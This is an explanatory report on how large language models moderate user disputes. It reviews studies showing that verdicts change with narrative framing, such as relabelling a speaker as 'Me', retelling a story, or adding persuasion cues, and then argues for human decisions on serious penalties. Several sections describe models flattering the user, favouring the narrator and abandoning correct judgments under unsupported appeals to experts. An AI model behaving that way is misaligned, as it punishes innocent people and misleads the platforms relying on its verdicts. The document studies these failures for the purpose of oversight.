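# The Risks of Automated Moderation Without Human Oversight When Narrative Framing Changes Verdicts

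## How language models moderate disputes and where people can intervene

Content moderation means checking what users post on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on violations. Many cases concern a single item, such as a spam link or a violent video. Others are disputes, in which one user complains about another and the platform must decide whether anyone broke a rule and who was responsible. Either kind of decision is a moderation verdict. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce some of these verdicts. How far a person can correct them depends on the process the platform builds around the model.

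### From complaint to appeal

An invented case shows the steps in moderating a dispute. On a gardening forum, Ruud advises a newcomer to prune a cherry tree in winter. Odile, another member, replies that he has given the same bad advice three times and asks whether he ever reads the answers. Ruud writes that he reads the ones worth reading. Odile calls him an idiot who is killing other people's trees. Ruud presses the report button, picks "personal attack" from a menu and adds his own two-line account of what happened.

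The forum's software combines the reported message, the earlier messages in the thread, the usernames and Ruud's two lines with a definition of the offence, a question and a fixed list of answers. The result is the prompt, the text that the language model receives. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models as labellers of online comments, contains prompts of this kind. One of them, for Wikipedia talk pages, defines a personal attack as an insulting, belittling, threatening or harassing remark aimed at a person. It exempts disagreement and firm but civil language, and the answer must be a single letter, A for yes or B for no. It omits the earlier comment. Another, on hate speech, places the earlier post above the reply for context, with an instruction to judge only the reply. Whether the prompt includes the earlier message matters a good deal for Odile, because her insult looks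 unprovoked without Ruud's jibe.

The model also follows instructions from outside the forum. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) describe a "prompt stack" in which the instructions of the company that built the model take priority over those of its customers. The company's instructions can therefore override a rule that the forum regards as fixed.

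The form of the model's output varies between systems. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, had models answer 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence was inconclusive and 3 if the policy's definition was inconclusive. Other systems return a flag with a category of harm, as Meta's LlamaGuard 3 does, or a probability, as Google's ShieldGemma does. To turn a probability into a decision, someone must set a cut-off. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, an audit of how such systems handle reclaimed slurs, used a cut-off of 0.5 for ShieldGemma and 0.7 for an older scoring service. A score of 0.6 would count as a breach at the lower cut-off but not at the higher one, so setting the cut-off is a policy decision.

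Ordinary software turns a label into a penalty, following settings that people chose. Reddit's Rules Hub, a tool that applies a language model to the rules of individual communities, lets volunteer moderators choose whether to send a suspect post to a queue, filter it, or remove it automatically, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026). On the gardening forum, the software deletes a message labeled "yes" and adds a strike to its writer's record. This is Odile's third strike, so she loses her account for thirty days. She appeals and writes that Ruud provoked her. The appeal adds new material and requires a second decision, and the forum again has to choose whether a person or a model makes it.

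### Three questions inside one complaint

In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton split the review of a flagged conversation into three decisions and had the models make each one separately.

| Question | Possible answers | In the gardening quarrel | What may depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack detection: did a personal attack occur? | Yes or no | Yes | Whether the message comes down |
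| Attacker identification: who made it? | One of the speakers | Odile | Whose record gets the strike |
| Blame attribution: whose behaviour was worse? | One of the speakers | Open to argument | How heavy the penalty is, and whether Ruud gets a warning too |

The questions move from fact towards evaluation, with less evidence available for the later ones. Farzi and colleagues used Wikipedia discussions in which three crowdworkers had marked the personal attacks, so the first two questions had recorded answers but the third, about blame, did not. As a proxy, they counted a blame verdict as "aligned" when the model named the annotated attacker, though they concede that this person may not always be the most problematic one in the conversation. Under this measure, a user who goaded another for a week without swearing would not count as the one to blame.

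If a platform submits one message by a known author, the second question is already settled. The model has to work out the answer when it receives a whole thread, or one party's summary of the thread. Blame always requires judgment, and a platform may be asking the model to assign it without meaning to. If a prompt about harassment includes the earlier messages, the model can weigh provocation, whatever the prompt's final question is.

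### What a prompted model does differently

Older moderation tools could not have judged who was to blame. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files, which suits terrorist videos and images of child sexual abuse that circulate repeatedly. Odile's sentence is new, so there is nothing to match. A keyword filter would catch the word "idiot", but it would also catch a member who wrote that he felt like an idiot for pruning in winter. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper written at Spotify, notes that small alterations defeat both methods.

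A trained classifier generalises from examples. People label a large set of posts according to written guidelines, and training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs fit those labels. ECNL (2025), a European civil liberties non-profit, says such systems are typically trained to predict what a human moderator would do. A classifier for insults would probably score Odile's message high. But a classifier can detect only what its labels cover, so a forum that changes its rule has to label posts again and retrain the model. Palla and colleagues note that relabelling the old data is often impractical.

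With a prompted language model, the policy text goes into the prompt, an approach that Palla and colleagues call "policy-as-prompt". The forum can change its rule by editing a sentence, and it can put all three questions to the same model. The drawback is that a prompt has to convey the whole policy by itself, whereas a large labelled dataset has enough examples to limit the effect of individual mistakes. Palla and colleagues review research which found that minor formatting changes, such as using bullet points instead of paragraphs or changing the capitalisation, can shift a model's performance. A model that is this sensitive to the form of its instructions may also be sensitive to the form of the complaint.

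### How far platforms have moved

Automated enforcement is older than language models of this kind. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, recalls that Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before any person saw it. The pandemic then shrank the human workforce, and platforms relied more on automation. According to Neumann and colleagues, trained classifiers were the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms in mid-2026, while people mostly reviewed edge cases and appeals or labelled training data. Language models were "not yet widely independently deployed", which Neumann and colleagues attribute to cost at scale, bias and weaker performance outside English.

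*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), published on October 1 by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes Meta and other companies as "actively moving toward" language models for enforcement. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) cites a report that Meta is rerouting requests for human review to these models. Reddit tested Rules Hub with moderators from more than 700 communities before opening the tool to newly created ones in August. The Next Web (2026) counts over 100,000 communities on the site, so the test covered less than one percent of them. Reddit does not consider the tool ready to replace existing systems in its larger or more complicated communities, but expects Rules Hub and related tools to eventually take over the enforcement work of Automod, its keyword-and-pattern system.

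The retirement of Perspective API also suggests a shift to generative models, though the evidence is limited. Perspective is a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, and prominent platforms have used it for years. It closes after December 31, 2026, and Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct help for customers who have to move elsewhere. Chance and Chang treat the closure as a sign of the broader shift, but the announcement mentions only evolving AI capabilities and "new challenges", so evidence of where customers are going has to come from the customers. *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, provides a little. In it, a forum owner asked whether to switch to a general language model and was told yes.

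### Where people can step in

A person can intervene in Odile's case at two points. Both are case review, in which a person decides the individual case. At the first, the model's "yes" goes into a queue, and a moderator looks at the thread before anyone loses an account. This takes time on every case, and the moderator usually starts from the machine's answer, which risks automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

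The second point where people can intervene is the appeal. By now Odile has been off the forum for some days, but the reviewer has her side of the story, which nobody had before. EFF wants human moderators to decide all appeals promptly. It also wants users to be able to supply context. Appeals help only the people who file them, and they work better for people who were wrongly punished than for people whose complaints were wrongly dismissed. If the model had cleared Odile, Ruud would have had no penalty to contest, and many complaints like his would end there unless the platform let the reporter appeal too.

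In system oversight, people test and correct the moderation system as a whole instead of deciding individual cases. Rules Hub lets moderators try a rule on older posts before switching it on, and afterwards read logs of what it did. Neumann and colleagues call for sensitivity analyses, which vary a prompt and record how the verdicts change. EFF asks for regular audits for bias, above all in languages with little training data and in conflict zones. These checks don't by themselves give Odile her account back, but they can reveal patterns that no single file contains. A moderator working through the queue sees one complaint at a time and can't know how the model would have ruled if it had been told differently.

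A platform can also use selective automation, in which the model decides only the cases that pass a reliability test and people decide the rest. Bachar and colleagues train a second, simpler model to estimate the chance that the language model's label is correct. The label stands if the estimate is above a threshold; otherwise, the case goes to a person. Their two "inconclusive" codes help route cases. A case with missing evidence goes to a senior reviewer, while one that the definition does not cover prompts a policy revision or further training. There is no settled way to combine these arrangements, and the Oversight Board is currently asking the public for views on routing, escalation to people, appeals and audits.

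### The same quarrel, told twice

Suppose the forum's software labels Ruud's messages "Me" and Odile's with her username because Ruud filed the report. If it instead labeled Odile's messages "Me" and Ruud's with his username, all four messages would stay word for word the same, but the narrative framing would change. Narrative framing means who narrates, in which grammatical person, and with what self-description. Ruud's two added lines are also part of the framing if they say only that he was trying to help, and a line from Odile about how much she cares for the forum would be too.

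A model has frame invariance if it gives the same verdict on both versions when only the framing differs. Odile wrote the insult in both, and everyone else's conduct is also the same, so all three answers should stay the same. If Odile's version adds that Ruud had abused her in private messages the week before, the model has new evidence, and a different verdict may be right.

A perspective swap test judges a dispute once with each party as narrator and compares the results. Farzi and colleagues ran a closely related test, replacing one username at a time with "Me" and comparing the answers with those for the original names. The answers about blame changed most. The flip rate is the share of disputes in which the verdict differs between two versions.

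A flip rate means little without a noise floor, the share of verdicts that change when the model gets the identical input again. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so repeated runs can disagree. Farzi and colleagues therefore ran each prompt ten times on three of their four models, but only once on the fourth, a commercial model, because of the cost. Suppose a model given Ruud's telling blames Odile in nine runs out of ten. Two runs on that same text will disagree 18 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.1, counted twice). Suppose that on Odile's telling it blames her in only two runs out of ten. The noise floor for that text is 32 percent, and one run on each telling will disagree 74 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 plus 0.1 × 0.2). Chance alone cannot explain a rate so far above both noise floors. But a flip rate of 25 percent could be mostly noise, and a tester who had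 run each version only once could not tell whether it was.

A flip rate also doesn't show the direction of the change. A model that picks at random between Ruud and Odile can have the same flip rate as one that always sides with the narrator. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) similarly objects that most studies in its field reduce sycophancy to a single flip rate.

The direction of a tilt matters because of sycophancy, which *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines as an excessive tendency to accommodate a user's perceived preferences or beliefs, even at the expense of sound judgment. Typically, a user states a wrong opinion and the model agrees. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agree more often when the opinion begins "I believe" than when it begins "They believe". Ruud, as "Me", has stated no opinion about the verdict, so sycophancy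 can explain a tilt towards him only if the model in effect treats "Me" as its user and assumes that he wants to be cleared.

Farzi and colleagues consider the effect closely related to sycophancy, but they also mention training data as a possible source. In online collections of conflict stories, readers find the narrator at fault less often than the other people involved, so a model trained on such text may have learned to associate the first person with being in the right. Odile loses her account under either explanation, but the difference matters to whoever has to repair the system. A line in the prompt stating that "Me" is not the user might help against sycophancy, but would probably do little against an association learned from the stories.

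## How much the way a story is told changes a model's verdict

Farzi and colleagues found that changing an attacker's username to "Me" in quarrels between Wikipedia editors made language models less likely to blame that person, by eight percentage points on average and by almost twenty in some models. Other researchers have worked mostly with private conflicts posted on Reddit, and they made larger changes to the text or the prompt. All of them found models whose verdicts changed with the way a story was told, but they disagree about how much the verdicts change and whether the changes help or hurt the narrator.

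### One username becomes "Me"

The Wikipedia quarrels come from Conversations Gone Awry, a public collection of 2,094 talk-page discussions that escalated and 2,094 comparable ones that did not. Farzi and colleagues kept only conversations with exactly one annotated personal attack, which is always the last message. These conversations have about three speakers on average, so picking a speaker at random would identify the attacker 36.1 percent of the time.

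The prompt consists of the transcript, a question, the permitted answers and the word "Answer:". It contains no platform rule or definition of an attack. In the neutral version, all speakers keep their usernames. The "Me" versions change one speaker's name both in front of that person's messages and in the list of answers. Farzi and colleagues also ran every version without the last message, so the models had to judge from the earlier messages alone. The table shows how often the four models combined named the annotated attacker or, for detection, answered yes.

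| Question | Final attack | All usernames kept | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame attribution | Visible | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| Blame attribution | Hidden | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% |
| Attacker identification | Visible | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| Attacker identification | Hidden | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| Attack detection | Visible | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
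| Attack detection | Hidden | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% |

Suppose a platform handles 1,000 such quarrels with the attack visible, and labels whoever files the report "Me". The models would blame the attacker in 585 cases if the attacker files the report and in 705 if another speaker does, a difference of 120 verdicts for the same conduct. With all usernames left in place, the figure would be 667, so attackers are blamed in 82 fewer cases when they file the report themselves and 38 more when someone else does. Hiding the attack widens the gap to 165 verdicts. Farzi and colleagues infer that models rely more on the framing when they have less evidence, which would matter for any complaint that arrives without the offending message.

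Detection barely changed, but the models missed about a quarter of the attacks they were shown. Every conversation in the sample ends in an attack, so the experiment cannot measure false alarms in the visible condition. The hidden condition gives some idea of how common they are. The models still answered yes about 30 percent of the time there, although the remaining messages contained no annotated attack. Some of those answers may be guesses about what came next.

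Farzi and colleagues looked separately at the cases in which a model had correctly detected a visible attack. Among these, the share of verdicts that blamed the attacker still fell from 67.7 percent to 57.7 percent when the attacker became "Me". Missed attacks, which give a model less reason to blame the attacker, therefore do not explain the shift in blame.

### Flips that cancel out, and right answers by elimination

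An average can hide verdicts that change in opposite directions, so Farzi and colleagues also calculate a "corruption rate". This is the share of cases a model gets wrong once the attacker is "Me", among those in which it named the attacker under the neutral version. For blame, the rate is 26.8 percent with the attack visible and 40.6 percent with it hidden.

These figures look much worse than a drop of eight to ten points, partly because the corruption rate covers only the cases that the model got right at the start. In the example above, 26.8 percent of the 667 correct verdicts is about 179. The net loss was only 82, so roughly 97 verdicts must have changed from wrong to right.

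Some of these flips are probably random, but Farzi and colleagues do not report how often verdicts flip by chance. Their detection results suggest that the rate may be sizeable. With the attack hidden, the overall share of yes answers moved by 0.2 points, yet the corruption rate for detection was 17.1 percent. When flips in both directions cancel almost exactly, chance is a more likely cause than the label. The corruption rate therefore overstates the effect of "Me". The fall in the average is more reliable, since random flips would tend to cancel out and the margins of error are about one point.

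The last column of the table shows that the models blame the attacker more often when an innocent speaker is "Me". Farzi and colleagues doubt that this reflects better judgment. In a two-person conversation, a model that avoids blaming "Me" can only choose the attacker. With more speakers, avoiding "Me" leaves more than one person to choose from, so the gain should shrink. For attacker identification with the attack visible, the gain fell from 13.1 points in conversations with two speakers to slightly below zero with six.

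This matters for moderation because a complaint like Ruud's has only two parties, so a model that avoids blaming the narrator will blame the other one. That verdict is right whenever the complaint is honest, even if the model has misread the thread. When the attacker complains first, the model blames the victim. A platform that tested its model only on honest complaints would give it a high score.

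The pooled figures also combine very different models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, blamed a visible attacker in 62.4 percent of neutral cases, 42.8 percent when the attacker was "Me" and 72.9 percent when it was somebody else, a gap of 30 points between the last two. The gap was 28 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 5 for Mistral-7B. The three figures for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini were 77.9, 75.8 and 76.8 percent, a gap of one point. A plain average of the four gaps would be 16 points, so the pooled 12 must weight the models unequally. The effect on a platform would depend on which model it used. About 300 verdicts per 1,000 would depend on who reports if it used Llama-3.1-8B in this way, and about ten if it used gpt-4.1-mini.

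Farzi and colleagues see a drawback in gpt-4.1-mini's behaviour. It blamed an innocent narrator in 13.8 percent of cases with the attack visible and 25.1 percent with it hidden, compared with 9.9 and 13.1 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. But a model that ignored the label entirely would also sometimes blame an innocent narrator by mistake. Llama's lower rates may come from a general tendency not to blame narrators, even guilty ones.

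Unlike a username, "Me" is first-person, but it is also a short, common word that looks odd in a list of account names. Some of the effect could come from that oddness. Farzi and colleagues did not rule this out by testing another plain word, such as "Editor", in its place.

### Rewriting the whole account

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how changes to longer accounts affect models' verdicts, and also measured a noise floor. They collected 2,939 posts from AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. The possible verdicts are that the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information.

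The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eleven variants of each post. Three made surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, two changed the point of view, and six added persuasion cues, such as a claim that friends agreed with the narrator. Four other models then judged the originals and the variants. The table gives the share of verdicts that differed from the judging model's usual verdict on the original.

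| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits change verdicts no more than chance would. However, their noise floor is high because it counts every post on which three runs of the same text were not unanimous. If two runs agree and the third differs, only two of the three pairs disagree. Comparing one run with another, as a flip rate does, would therefore give a floor of about 5.5 percent instead of 8.3. Against that lower floor, surface edits have a small effect. In GPT-4.1, their flip rate of 7.3 percent exceeds even the model's floor under the original method,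 which is 3.9 percent. The flip rate for point-of-view changes is far above the floor by either method.

The point-of-view figure is harder to interpret. Posts on this forum are already in the first person, and the "first-person" variant keeps the "I", removes the forum's slang and ends with a question such as "Am I at fault?" It still flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts. The third-person variant, which calls the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3 percent. The researchers also gave the judging models different instructions and answer labels for each format. Grammatical person might account for the six-point difference between the variants, but the rest could come from the missing slang, the rewriting or the new labels.

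Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict, but one noted unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that even a careful change of viewpoint can alter how deliberate an act seems. The 24.3 percent is best read as the effect of retelling a story in another register and asking about it in other words, not of changing the pronoun alone. The swap to "Me" comes closer to isolating the pronoun's effect.

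The paper also gives two incompatible figures for how often the rewrites changed a model's original verdict of "no one at fault". The breakdown by original verdict gives 54.0 percent, but 30.2 percent appears once, beside an example, as an "overall flip rate". The lower figure matches Qwen's point-of-view rate in the table above, so it may be a copying error.

The flip rates by original verdict are also inconsistent with the reported overall rate of 12.4 percent. They are 50.6 percent for "everyone at fault", 29.8 percent for "narrator at fault" and 8.9 percent for "other party at fault", which made up 55.6 percent of the original verdicts. The remaining verdicts would have to flip about 17 percent of the time to produce the overall rate, but the breakdown puts each of those categories at nearly 30 percent or more. This makes both the overall rate and the category rates unsafe to quote as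 measurements. The ranking of the categories is plausible, since verdicts that spread or withhold blame tend to belong to closer cases.

### When defending oneself backfires

The persuasion cues flipped fewer verdicts, but some shifted them in a clear direction. A sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 points. Surprisingly, a sentence meant to help the narrator, declaring that they had done nothing wrong, also raised that share, by 1.9 points.

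Van Nuenen and Sachdeva give the example of a man whose girlfriend gets anxious after drinking caffeine. She asks him for a cup of Earl Grey, he tries to talk her out of it, and she feels judged. Three of the four models originally found no one at fault. In a variant of the story, he ends by saying "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of asking whether he was wrong to doubt her decision. Those three models then blamed him, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

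Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. The verdicts may also have changed because the edits removed other details from the story. The researchers instructed Gemini to remove any statement that contradicted the new one, and in one example it removed the sentence "I felt bad for blowing up". A human judge might also count the missing regret against the narrator. Whether a changed verdict is an error depends on how much the removed sentence mattered as evidence.

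Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, avoided this difficulty by adding short scenes unrelated to the dispute, such as a pleasant ski run or a foul smell, to the instructions before 250 posts from the same forum. Unpleasant scenes made verdicts harsher, and in Llama-3.2-3B they raised the share of "everyone at fault" verdicts by 9.5 percent. Pleasant scenes made the three small models tested more favourable to the poster. GPT-4.1 showed no statistically significant change. Because the scenes were irrelevant to the disputes, these shifts are easier to call mistakes than the ones that persuasion cues produce.

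### The layout of the prompt

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested changes to the prompt while keeping the posts the same. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8 percent of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system message, a separate part of the prompt that developers normally write, changed 22.5 percent. This move changed 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts, even though GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models when given the same input again.

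Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that prompt layout matters more than anything else they varied. But the comparison is biased toward that conclusion, because they tested layout on a sample in which each of the four main verdicts made up a quarter of the cases. In the full collection, more than half of the original verdicts were "other party at fault", the most stable category. A sample with fewer stable cases will produce more flips, whatever the researchers change. The figures still show that a forum could alter many verdicts by rearranging its prompt, but not that layout matters more than how the story is told.

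When the researchers sent only the post, without instructions, 55 percent of verdicts changed. The share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. The models replied in free text, and another model sorted the replies into the five verdicts. The sorting model matched human raters only about half the time, so part of the 55 percent is sorting error. It was better at identifying whether a reply blamed the narrator at all, so the drop in blame is more reliable than the 55 percent figure.

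Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the special sample to test four models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and found an overall flip rate of 19.4 percent. The most informative comparisons are between versions of the same underlying model, where extended reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three structured layouts in 67.8 percent of cases without extended reasoning and 69.2 percent with it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 58.6 and 61.3 percent. OpenAI's o3-mini scored almost twenty points higher than GPT-4.1, but the two differ in more than reasoning.

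Shaw and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that reasoning removed most of the effect of the irrelevant scenes. But their scenarios were short and had an obviously better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring them. The Reddit posts have no such option, and long reasoning may give a model more ways to argue either side. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, the posts on which reasoning models most often reconsidered also had the least stable verdicts.

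### Judging a stranger and answering a user

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge a story's narrator differently when the narrator is the user rather than a stranger. The study gave seven models 200 AmItheAsshole posts, each in two ways. One version asked the model to evaluate "the narrator's actions", as if a stranger had written the post, and the other presented the post alone, as a message from the user. The text of the post was identical in both, including every "I". A separate model, GPT-4.1, then classified each reply by whether it implied that the poster had acted wrongly.

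All seven models were more lenient when the person being judged was the user rather than a stranger. GPT-5 found 143 of the 200 strangers in the wrong. When the same people appeared as users, it dropped that judgment in 58 cases, or 40.6 percent. Of the 57 people it had cleared as strangers, it found only two in the wrong as users. Llama-3.3-70B dropped 46.3 percent of its negative judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped the smallest share, 27.7 percent, and never found a user in the wrong after clearing the same person as a stranger. Random variation would not produce such one-sided shifts.

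However, the two conditions differ in the request as well as the narrator. The stranger's version asks for an evaluation, while the user's version adds no request to the post. A model may reply to a bare post with sympathy or advice even if it would give the same verdict when asked. The classification had only two categories, so a reply that passed no judgment presumably counted as clearing the poster. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test without instructions also changed both the narrator and the request, so its steep fall in blame cannot show the effect of either alone. A cleaner experiment would ask the same question in both conditions and change only whose post it was.

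Li and colleagues then told the models how the user had been feeling. Saying that the user was lonely raised the share of withheld judgments by a further 12.9 points on average, distress raised it by 10.3, and even joy raised it by 7.8. This comparison is cleaner because both versions use the bare post and differ only in the description of the user's mood. On a platform, the equivalent would be an appeal that begins by describing how badly the writer has slept since the ban.

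None of these designs gives the model both parties' versions of one dispute. Cheng and colleagues came closer in a 2025 study of sycophancy on posts from the same forum. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, they presented models with opposing framings of a conflict and found that the models affirmed both perspectives in nearly half of the cases. This resembles a perspective swap test, and the result is troubling for moderation because it suggests that whoever writes in will often be told they were right. Affirming both sides is consistent only if the model's verdict is that no one was at fault. That verdict is available on Reddit, but it is less useful to a forum that must decide whether to suspend Odile.

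### Pressure from experts and majorities

Complainants also cite other people, saying that the whole thread agrees with them or that a moderator on another site said the same. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied such appeals on benchmark questions with two possible answers. They told nine models that experts or most people favoured one of the answers, without giving a reason. The favoured answer was correct according to the benchmark in half of the tests and incorrect in the rest.

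A model should accept good corrections more often than bad ones, and on factual questions the models did. With strong nudges, they corrected 40.2 percent of their wrong answers and abandoned 31.8 percent of their right ones. On moral questions the two rates were nearly equal, at 36.8 and 37.1 percent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot distinguish helpful pressure from harmful pressure on moral questions.

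The models' baseline accuracy weakens this reading. Before any nudge, they answered 50.3 percent of the moral questions correctly, about what guessing between two options would achieve. GPT-4o scored 48.6 percent. If the first answers are unrelated to the benchmark's labels, sorting them into right and wrong is close to sorting them at random, so we should expect similar rates in both groups. The result shows that models yield to unsupported appeals to authority in about a third of such cases, but it provides little evidence about whether they could recognise a good correction on a moral question they understood.

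Kim and Flanigan also tried instructing the models to judge independently of outside consensus. This cut harmful changes on moral questions from 37.1 to 16.3 percent, and helpful ones from 36.8 to 17.2 percent. A similar instruction in a forum's prompt might make verdicts steadier, but not necessarily better. Asking the models to reason first raised both rates to about 51 percent.

### Why a model might favour the narrator

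Sycophancy most easily explains Li and colleagues' results, because the models judged the same post more leniently when its writer was the user. It could explain the Wikipedia experiment only if the models took "Me" to be their user, and Farzi and colleagues suggest that this link forms in training. Developers train chat models to give replies that human raters prefer. If raters prefer replies that take their side, a model may learn to favour whoever speaks in the first person.

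The other possible explanation is the training text, where readers tend to side with narrators. Psychologists have found more generally that people accept a narrator's view of events as the neutral one. The rewritten Reddit posts offer some support for this. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the forum's idiom or moved a story into the third person, 1,852 verdicts went from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 1,254 went the other way. We would expect this if models had learned that the forum usually clears narrators, and the rewrites removed the signs that a post came from there. The changed answer labels could also have contributed to the shift.

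Neither explanation predicts that an open claim of innocence should hurt the narrator, as it did in the same study. Perhaps models respond to both the narrator's position and the credibility of what the narrator says. "Me" changes only the position, while "I did nothing wrong" adds a claim that, on the forum, may often have come from people whom readers then found at fault. This is a guess that no one has tested.

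Every version of the prompt in the Wikipedia experiment presents the messages in the same order, so order does not cause the changes in verdict. Training plays a part, since gpt-4.1-mini's verdicts changed much less than Llama-3.1-8B's. Farzi and colleagues propose training models on several tellings of the same conversation and penalising any change of verdict that the evidence does not support, but they have not tried it.

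### What the experiments cover

The direction of the bias depends on the task. Models favor the narrator when they have to pick a culprit from a transcript, and they favor the user when they reply to the user directly. When the model is given a formal question with fixed answers, arguing the case can count against the narrator. A platform cannot infer the direction of its own system's bias from any one of these experiments, because a complaint form may combine a transcript that labels the user "Me", a plea in the user's own words and a fixed list of answers.

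Of the five papers, only the one by Farzi and colleagues uses disputes from a platform and asks the questions a moderator has to settle, but it gives the model no rule to apply. A real moderation prompt would normally define a personal attack. The stability of the detection results suggests that a definition might keep the verdict stable too, but it might also leave the question of provocation as open as before. The conversations are all in English and all end with the attack, whereas a reported thread often continues after the insult. The Reddit studies concern moral advice, where no one loses an account and only one party tells their side.

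The newest models in these five papers are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, and only Li and colleagues tested them. None of the papers covers a model released in 2026, and they give little reason to expect newer models to be steadier. GPT-5 had the second-highest rate of withheld judgments among the seven models. Kim and Flanigan found that models with better factual knowledge resisted misleading pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones, and Shaw and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its sensitivity to irrelevant scenes. Framing shifted gpt-4.1-mini's verdicts only slightly on the Wikipedia test, so a model can come close to frame invariance there, but this has to be measured for each model and each prompt.

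## The case for a human decision whenever the penalty is serious

Some people hold that nobody should lose an account, a livelihood or a reputation because of a machine's verdict alone, however consistent its verdicts are. They would still object if a platform responded to these findings by choosing the model that framing affects least. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on distributing humanitarian aid, adopts a similar rule for its system, which may queue cases for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

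Under such a rule, the gardening forum's model could remove spam, delete Odile's insult and put her case in a queue, but a person would have to decide on the thirty-day suspension before it began. This goes further than a right to appeal. *The right to human decision* lists appeal as one form of such a right, alongside a right to opt out of automated decisions and a ban on machines making certain kinds of decision.

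The rule does not require a person to review a case when the model wrongly dismisses a harassment complaint, because nobody receives a penalty. Protecting the user who complained would require extending the rule to dismissed complaints about serious harm.

Four arguments support requiring a human decision whenever the penalty is serious, and they make different assumptions about the model. Huq (2020) raises doubts about most of them in *A Right to a Human Decision*, which considers decisions by the state, such as those on bail and welfare, and concludes that none of the usual grounds justifies a general right to a human decision.

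### Reasons from someone who can understand the answer

The argument from respect runs as follows.

1. Anyone who imposes a serious penalty owes the affected person reasons for it.
2. Giving reasons is part of an exchange, so whoever gives them must be able to understand a reply and reconsider.
3. A language model can write out reasons, but it cannot understand a reply in the way that this exchange requires.
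4. So a person has to make the decision and explain it.

Premise 2 distinguishes reasons from text that only looks like reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to have generative AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which would cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A response to the post, AUSPUBLAW's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025), objects that producing a written justification is different from doing the intellectual and moral work of justifying a decision.

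Premise 3 can be disputed, because chatbots respond to replies and often change their answers. But on moral questions, the models Kim and Flanigan tested changed their verdicts about a third of the time when told only that experts or most people disagreed, and a change made for that reason is poor evidence that the model understood the reply.

Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that people sentenced to life in prison, or refused cover for life-saving treatment, deserve a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake in their particular lives. This argument would hold even if human experts agreed with every machine verdict. Susienka considers such a decision part of recognition respect, the respect we owe others as persons. She adds that people who hand over these decisions harm themselves, because they stop exercising their moral capacities.

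Her examples involve relationships that carry duties, such as those between doctor and patient or judge and defendant. A volunteer who has run the gardening forum for years and knows Odile may have a similar duty to her. It is less clear that a contract moderator with a minute per case has one to a stranger. A thirty-day suspension from a gardening forum is also far less serious than a life sentence. The argument is strongest where a suspension costs people their income or publicly marks them as abusers.

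Huq doubts that human decisions are more respectful than automated ones. A hurried official may be biased or contemptuous, and a welfare applicant may prefer a machine to a powerful stranger who goes through their failings. He also suspects that the wish for human contact is partly a taste that later generations may not share. Exposure to a human reviewer matters little for Odile, who quarrelled in public, but it matters more to someone who reports the spread of intimate images and wants as few people as possible to see the file.

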